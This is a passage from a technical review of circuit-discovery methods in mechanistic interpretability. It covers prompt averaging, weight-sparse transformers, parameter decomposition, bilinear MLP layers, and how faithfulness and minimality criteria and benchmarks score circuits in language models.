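The method explains why an attention head attends to a particular token. It splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and treats what earlier components write along these directions as possible signals. It removes the most important signals until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

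The circuits fell into families, but the families differed between models:

| Model | How the circuits grouped |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | By the order of the names |
| Pythia-160M | Mainly by wording |
| Gemma 2 2B | No sharp boundary by either |

In GPT-2 small, circuits for the two name orders shared many signals, but one name mover head received very different signals depending on the order. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is the second name. Several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover detects that mark. When the right answer comes first, the circuit relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. A list of heads would miss this difference because the same head copies the name in both cases. The families were clearer when the researchers compared signals than when they compared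 only components or edges.

For each family, Franco and colleagues choose a representative, the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others. This is a useful compromise because a person can study a few representatives but not thousands of separate graphs. The account of name order is only suggestive, though, because the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals.

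### What averaging hides

Most task-level methods average each edge's score over many prompts. This removes effects specific to individual prompts, such as those of a particular name, and picks out edges that recur. It can also hide edges that matter a lot on a few prompts. An edge that scores 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so it would rank below an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages zero.

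Averaging can also make two mechanisms look like one. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao mixed addition problems with the unrelated task of recalling which object is in which box, then searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
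| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Almost all of its edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits, so it was probably a combination of the two rather than a shared mechanism. Someone with only the mixed dataset couldn't have learned this from the circuit's high faithfulness.

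The same thing may happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the wording or the number of people mentioned, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first object but 0.27 on the eighth.

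*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of templates is unlimited. But Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same mechanism. Rai and colleagues' transfer tests are better evidence of whether two mechanisms differ than a comparison of edges, though if transfer fails in only one direction, one mechanism could include the other.

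Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before averaging. They recorded which edges mattered on each prompt, grouped prompts with similar patterns, and found a circuit for each group. In all seven cases where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other, the method mostly put the two variants in different groups. For the less clear-cut pairs, its circuits weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups. So the method can suggest where a task contains several mechanisms, but the researchers treat its groups as hypotheses.

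Many real questions have no obvious set of similar prompts to group or average. *Query Circuits* (2026) instead searches for a circuit that explains a model's answer to one question. On questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average. These circuits are small for fairly complicated questions, but they leave much of the model's performance unexplained.

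## Networks made so that their weights can be read

The 2020 definition put the network's own weights on the edges of a circuit. In ordinary transformers those weights are hard to read, because there are so many and because interference makes some of the largest meaningless. Some researchers therefore train networks with few weights, split the weights of a trained network into simpler pieces, or use a kind of MLP layer whose weights can be analysed exactly.

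### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training starts with an ordinary dense model. After each step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, and the share they keep shrinks over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough to keep.

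Weight sparsity gives the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning that they lack in a dense model. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the sparse model can't use any arbitrary set of directions. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

Nodes can therefore be very small. Each is a single neuron, a single coordinate (or "channel") of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single coordinate of the stream that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes one makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the main advantage is being certain that the interactions are sparse and include no interference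 weights.

Gao and colleagues use 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, they train a mask that keeps or removes each node, fixing each removed node at its average activation over the training text. They look for the fewest nodes that keep the loss on the task to 0.15 or less, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

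### Closing a string

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding of the opening mark enters the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read it. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
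4. The head copies the value to the end of the string. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

If the second neuron's signal were 2 or −2 and the head put 90% of its attention on the opening mark, the head would pass on 1.8 or −1.8.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, including those nine, so someone could plausibly find the circuit from the weights without knowing the task. This is very close to what the 2020 definition was meant to describe. However, some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

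A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this is right, long lists should cause mistakes, because two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did start closing nested lists with a single bracket when they were long. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence for the circuit than its small size, since the researchers derived the prediction from the circuit and tested it on the unpruned model.

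The bracket circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

The sparse model's circuits were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted its training text equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model badly damaged the model's performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

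Making a model of a given size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

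Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer that translates activations in both directions. Training rewards good predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a way that the bridge can find, but not that its weights form the same circuit as the sparse model's.

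### Circuits that pruning invents

Every edge in a sparse circuit is a real weight, but the pruned network may still use it differently from the full one. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsensical task, in which "is" should follow a clause about a man and "when" should follow a clause about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version, which used "he" and "she".

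Other circuits relied on mechanisms that the full model didn't use. In one, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. Another test used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Because the two people always had opposite genders during pruning, a circuit could get the right answer by using the wrong person's name. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

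Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value. This made the circuits smaller but, in hindsight, perhaps less faithful. So sparse training can make the edges readable, but it doesn't determine which edges belong to the circuit.

### Explaining one weight at a time

One way to avoid pruning is to study each weight on its own, across all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for weights in the MLP layers of Gao and colleagues' model and three other models. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to write up to 100 short programs as attempts to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

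To test a program, the researchers restored the weight only in the places where the program identified it as mattering. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it in those places leaves a rise of 0.0001, the program accounts for 75% of the effect. They required a program to account for at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere else to recover no more than 25%. To rule out vague descriptions, they also rejected programs that applied to more than half of the tokens. The description also had to hold up across ten new samples of text.

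| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The success rate was higher for the sparse models' most influential weights, at about a quarter. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the programs, but the ranking of the four models didn't change.

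One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appears to detect numbers. Some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, which a label for the whole neuron would miss. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their descriptions show when a weight matters, not what it computes. The programs also can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some of the unexplained weights may have a clear role.

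### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Parameter decomposition leaves the network unchanged and aims to write its weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed on any one input.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows what such a division could look like. The matrix that stores the features has two rows and five columns, and no single entry means much. But the matrix is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. Each of these maps one feature to its direction. If only the third feature is active, the other four matrices contribute nothing and could be removed. A standard method such as singular value decomposition would split the original matrix into at most two pieces, so it couldn't give each feature its own piece.

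Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It uses gradients to estimate which components matter for each input, and trains the top few to reproduce the network's output by themselves. A penalty on the rank of the active components' matrices keeps those components simple. Each component is as large as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say the method was impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings.

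Their replacement splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece reads its input along the direction V_c and writes its output along the direction U_c. If V_c is (1, −1), the piece writes 2U_c for the input (3, 1) and nothing for the input (3, 3). A second network predicts how important each piece is at each token, as a number g_c from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1 and checks that the output hardly changes.

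*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods recover the known mechanisms of toy models, including mechanisms in superposition. In one earlier study, one of these methods found the induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task.

### Five terms in the loss

For a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues added two terms to the loss and called the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

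| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random removal | Changes in the output when unimportant pieces are partly or fully removed at random |
| Adversarial removal (new) | The same changes when an optimiser chooses the removals that do the most damage |
| Importance | Σ g_c^p, where p is a positive constant, so that few pieces count as important |
| Frequency (new) | g_c^p × log₂(1 + the piece's total importance over the batch), summed over all uses |
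| Remainder | The squared size of W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ |

The frequency term penalizes a piece for doing two unrelated jobs. A piece that is fully important at 14 tokens gets a penalty of 14 × log₂ 15, or about 55. Splitting the jobs between two pieces, each fully important at 7 of those tokens, reduces the total penalty to 2 × 7 × log₂ 8 = 42.

The removal terms are strict because unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination. Suppose one piece raises the score of a token by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so both count as important. Without this rule, a decomposition could contain a separate component for each training example that reproduces the right output but has nothing to do with how the network works. The rule excludes such a lookup table because switching on the components for other examples would ruin the output.

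### Weights as nodes

Treating rank-one pieces of the weights as nodes changes the unit of a circuit. A direction in the activations, such as an SAE feature, represents information present in a layer, whereas a rank-one piece represents an operation the layer performs on that information. Two pieces that read the same direction but write different ones are separate nodes. In the 2020 definition, a connection from one direction to another was an edge, but here it is a node.

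The edges between pieces are no longer weights. Bushnaq and colleagues score each edge on a single prompt, as

(gradient of the later piece's activation) × (the earlier piece's activation) × (the earlier piece's importance)

A piece's activation is V_cᵀx, which measures how much of the piece's input direction is present in x. The gradient ignores routes through other pieces. So the nodes are parts of the network's parameters, but the graph is an attribution graph with the usual limits. It can't produce the output without the original model, and it shows how strongly one piece influences another but not what function relates them.

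Attention is a partial exception. The score between a query piece and a key piece depends on a product of their written directions and the distance between the tokens, which can be computed almost entirely from the weights. One such pair interacts most strongly at short distances, in several heads at once. Removing its query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. This account treats "attend to the previous token" as one mechanism shared among heads, which a graph with a node for each head would split up.

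### A princess and her crown

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. When they made more pieces available, the number in use stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, tend to split their features into narrower ones as they grow.

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers first looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicts "her" when everything else is removed. Six were enough, and they formed two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. Alone, the six pieces predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's.

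The six-piece circuit fails the stricter test. When an optimiser could choose which of the discarded pieces to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Pruning against such an optimiser gave a graph with 150 pieces, which still predicted "her" with a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six pieces are part of the mechanism, but they don't include the parts that suppress other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking, and Drori's nonsensical task is consistent with this.

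The researchers didn't try to explain all 150 pieces, and the decomposition isn't fully robust. With only the important pieces, weighted by their importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 9% of its training. An optimiser given enough steps could also find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. Some of this may be unavoidable, because an optimiser can exploit random interference that a good explanation should leave out.

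Researchers can test VPD's claims by editing weights, as they could with the 2020 work. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, after which the model tended to complete them as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers admit that they picked a favourable case. In *interpreting language model parameters*, a forum post about the work, they say that the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, though they have so far shown it only on a small model.

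### Layers that multiply

Both of these approaches leave the activation function inside each MLP layer in place. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove it. A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Llama's MLP layers are similar but also apply an activation function to one of the vectors. The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies inputs together. Its output number k is

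g_k(x) = Σ_i Σ_j W_ki V_kj x_i x_j

The products W_ki V_kj form a three-way table, called a third-order tensor. Each entry gives the effect of a pair of inputs on one output and is the same for every prompt. The tensor describes the layer completely and can be computed without running the network on any data.

If row k of W is (1, 0) and row k of V is (0, 1), then g_k = x₁x₂, which is an AND gate when each input is 0 or 1. The weights show that the gate needs both inputs, whereas the gradient at (0, 0) is zero for both.

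The full table is too large to read. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the dimensions in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, would have about 1.8 billion entries, computed from fewer than 5 million weights. Pearce and colleagues therefore summarise it with eigenvectors. For any chosen output, or any weighted combination of outputs, the table reduces to a symmetric matrix Q, and

output = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_iᵀx)²

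Each eigenvector v_i is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue λ_i is the strength and sign of that direction's effect. For the AND gate, this gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions explain the output. Pearce and colleagues found interpretable structure of this kind in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with standard ones. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same idea, found that the directions were easier to interpret when training included noise and a penalty on large weights.

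With bilinear layers, the weights of an MLP layer again fix the connections through it, and those connections apply to every input. Transformers had made this part of the 2020 definition the hardest to keep. But each edge joins two inputs to one output, much as a QK circuit gives a score to a pair of features. The analysis is also exact only within a layer. Feeding one bilinear layer into another produces products of four inputs, so the table of connections grows very quickly with depth. The method also needs a model with bilinear layers, so it doesn't apply directly to the language models people already use.

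## Which subgraph counts as the circuit

Researchers who agree on the nodes and edges still have to pick a subgraph. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so the number of possible subgraphs has about 9,600 digits. Nobody can check them all, and researchers need a rule for deciding which ones are good enough to call the circuit. Most of the rules in use derive from three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed along with their indirect-object circuit.

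### Faithful, complete and minimal

Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, and F(X) for the average score on the task when only the parts in X run normally and everything else is ablated. C \ K means the circuit without the parts in K. The criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C. Damaging the circuit should have the same effect as doing the same damage to the full model.
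- **Minimality:** for every part v of C, there is some K, not containing v, for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. Every part should matter, at least once certain others are gone.

Suppose a model has three heads, a, b and u. Either a or b alone is enough to produce the right answer, and u does nothing. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
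|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| a, b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a, b, u | Yes | Yes | No |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing a from it lowers the score to 0, while the full model without a still gets the right answer through b. The second circuit is minimal only because the definition allows K to be removed first, and b is essential once a is gone. Under a simpler rule that removed one part at a time, both heads would count as redundant.

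A circuit that leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely can outperform the model, which makes it unfaithful too. The full model is always perfectly faithful and complete, so those two criteria are useful only alongside a preference for small circuits.

Checking completeness takes a lot of computation because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Many papers therefore use a faster test called necessity, which removes the whole circuit and checks that the rest of the model can no longer do the task. The circuit made of a alone fails this test too, since b remains and can still do the task.

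### Testing the published circuits

None of these criteria specifies how small "small" is. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as to do worse. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
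- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
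| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is harsh enough to reject a very faithful circuit. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail because it never scored higher than the model. The independence test could be too lenient, because a circuit passes whenever the test doesn't detect a dependence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the test would miss one.

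They also ran a much easier test, comparing the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

One result casts doubt on necessity tests. For the same two circuits, patching counterfactual values into the whole model did less damage than patching them into the circuit alone. This may be because patching only the circuit mixes values from two prompts, while patching the whole model leaves it in a consistent state. The effect disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead of counterfactual values. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit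 by.

### The same circuit with different scores

Faithfulness depends on how one ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace the values of nodes, edges or whole paths
- which substitute values to use
- whether to ablate at every token position
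- whether to start from the normal run or the counterfactual one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The indirect-object circuit's score of 87% came from replacing nodes with averages at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the median score rose to well over 100%. Replacing edges is arguably the fairer test, because the circuit is a claim about edges. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position or used values from other prompts instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

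A circuit's score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit.

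Results also vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on most prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is no correct circuit independent of the method used to measure it. Their example is one of the compiled models, which calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which the model needs but which are the same on every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with zero destroys this information, while replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing. So the edge belongs in the circuit under the first ablation but not under the second.

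This also explains why ACDC did badly on the compiled models when it replaced activations with counterfactual values. Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the circuits that are correct when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuits that are correct for counterfactual values, ACDC recovered them perfectly, and so did two other methods once they were applied to edges.

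In their view, the choice of ablation partly defines the task. If the ablation replaces activations with zeros, the indirect-object circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name at all. If it replaces them with averages over similar sentences, the averages already carry the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to determine which name.

### Scoring the methods

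The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, compares discovery methods without fixing the size of the circuit. Let f(k) be the share of the model's performance that a method's circuit recovers when it has a fraction k of the edges. The benchmark calculates two scores:

circuit performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

circuit–model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. The first score rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. The second rewards circuits that behave like the model, so lower is better.

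The two scores can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits recover 0.5, 1.2, 1.3 and 1 of the model's performance at four evenly spaced sizes, and another's recover 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1. The average performance ratios are 1 and 0.925, so the first method ranks higher on that score. The average distances from the model's performance are 0.25 and 0.075, so the second method ranks higher on the other. The rankings differ because the first method's circuits outperform the model at two sizes, which raises both its ratio and its distance.

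According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the version of EAP-IG that blends the input embeddings has the best average performance on MIB, and other attribution methods are competitive. But a method with a good average can still do badly on a new task. In their own study, they used a copying task to compare circuits of equal size in models with at least 160 million parameters. EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits. The researchers suggest that EAP-IG did badly because it ranks each edge separately, so the top-ranked edges may not connect to form a working circuit.

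### Four kinds of minimal

A perfect measure of faithfulness still wouldn't settle which circuit is right. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six nodes:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. Hadad and colleagues count a circuit as faithful only if it gives the right output on every input, and distinguish four grades of minimality:

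| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The second example is not minimal, because it still works when v₂ and v₃ are both removed. Removing parts one at a time does not reveal this, since removing either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit.

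This network has five subset-minimal circuits. One is v₁ alone, and each of the other four combines v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. All five are correct on every possible input, yet v₁ shares no nodes with the other four. Choosing the smallest circuit gives v₁ here, but it doesn't always give a single answer. In the three-head example, a and b are equally small.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in trained networks. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and enumerated every valid explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. They found multiple circuits with no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched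 the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. The networks were tiny, so the work left open whether language models have the same problem.

### Seventy-five circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a random sequence. Given "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". The real prompts repeated five tokens, with ten distracting tokens in between. Because the words are unrelated, the researchers could change them without changing the task.

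They sorted words by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and made four sets of prompts, ranging from rare words to very common ones. A fifth set mixed all four in proportion to their frequency. For each model and set, they ran ACDC on three independent samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

All 75 circuits did well on standard checks. Each outperformed 100 random subgraphs of the same size, and removing any one circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0.44% or less. In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own set.

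In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, a small but statistically reliable difference. Only 15% of the edges that ever appeared in the largest model's circuits were common to all five sets, compared with 66% in the smallest model. These results could easily be taken as evidence that large models process rare and common words through different circuits.

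To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five sets, added a band's own edges, and measured how much the accuracy improved on each set. They defined

transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other sets / improvement on the band's own set

If the added edges were specific to that band, this ratio would be well below 1. It was 0.81 in the smallest model and between 0.93 and 0.97 in the others. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own set and 73.3 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point.

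The paper describes the added edges as ones found in only one set. Its other finding is that such edges contribute almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with improvements that equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The added edges may have included every edge outside the common ones. If so, the ratio would still be evidence against specialisation, because it would cover all the edges that could have been specialised.

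A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points remained on the band's own set. It vanished when the researchers ablated with zeros, but that comparison is less informative because zeros also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy. When they ablated with averages, the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

Whole circuits also transferred well, but not perfectly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the extra edges in the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, so it doesn't seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

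What the circuits share depends on how strictly one defines sharing. Edges common to all five sets recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. These edges included the usual copying mechanism of previous-token heads and induction heads.

Much of the variation came from the search itself. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band. Yet a circuit found with one sample of prompts worked just as well on another sample. The researchers think that routes are often interchangeable, and that small differences in the prompts determine which one ACDC keeps.

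The tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers built a case where they knew there was one. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on MLPs. The same procedure found circuits that overlapped by 0.21 between rules and 0.79 within a rule, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, though naturally occurring ones may be subtler.

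### Keeping more edges than the circuit has

The study also identified a reason such problems are easy to miss. Many researchers find a circuit made of edges but test it by keeping its nodes intact. If a circuit uses one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, this test lets all 100 carry their normal values. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this test source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the chosen edge.

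They tested the edges common to all five sets both ways. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. An incomplete circuit can look almost perfect in the source-level test because that test restores the connections the circuit lacks.

Transfer tests like those of Rai and colleagues therefore need to keep only a circuit's own edges intact. Franco and colleagues compared signals as well as edges, so their families of indirect-object circuits may still reflect real differences in mechanism.

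### Overlap produced by tie-breaking

Researchers can also overstate how similar two circuits are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 416 million parameters to write short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Given some known statements and a goal, the model has to predict the next tactic, a command that advances the proof.

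They used nine tasks with known structures, four simple and five compound. In one simple task, the model has proofs of p and q and must prove "p and q". In one compound task, it must prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, so it has to choose the left side and then combine p with q. They varied names and irrelevant statements at random, which let them change how they extracted circuits while keeping the underlying proof rules fixed.

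They extracted three kinds of graph from each model:

- The core circuit contains the attention outputs and MLP neurons that are enough to preserve the prediction.
- The extended support graph adds the parts that read from the residual stream, write to it and direct attention.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph contains the fewest top-ranked parts, among the sizes tested, that keep the loss below a set limit.

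A paper could reasonably call any of these "the circuit".

Sheng and Fu then compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They ranked the attention heads in each model by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them, and compared the top ten. The overlap depended on how ties were broken, because many heads had the same number of connections. When the code took tied heads in order, the overlap was 0.67 on prompts that both models solved and 0.55 on near misses, which would suggest that the models share much of their circuitry. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03 on both sets of prompts.

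The models have 1,024 heads each. In the extreme case where every head was tied in both models, taking the first ten from each would give an overlap of 1, but only because of how the heads are numbered. Picking ten at random from each would give about 0.005.

High overlap can also mean little if random selections overlap almost as much. When the researchers extracted circuits twice from the same model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78–0.80. In the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77. Between the dense and sparse models, these groups overlapped by 0.16 on solved prompts, about what chance would produce.

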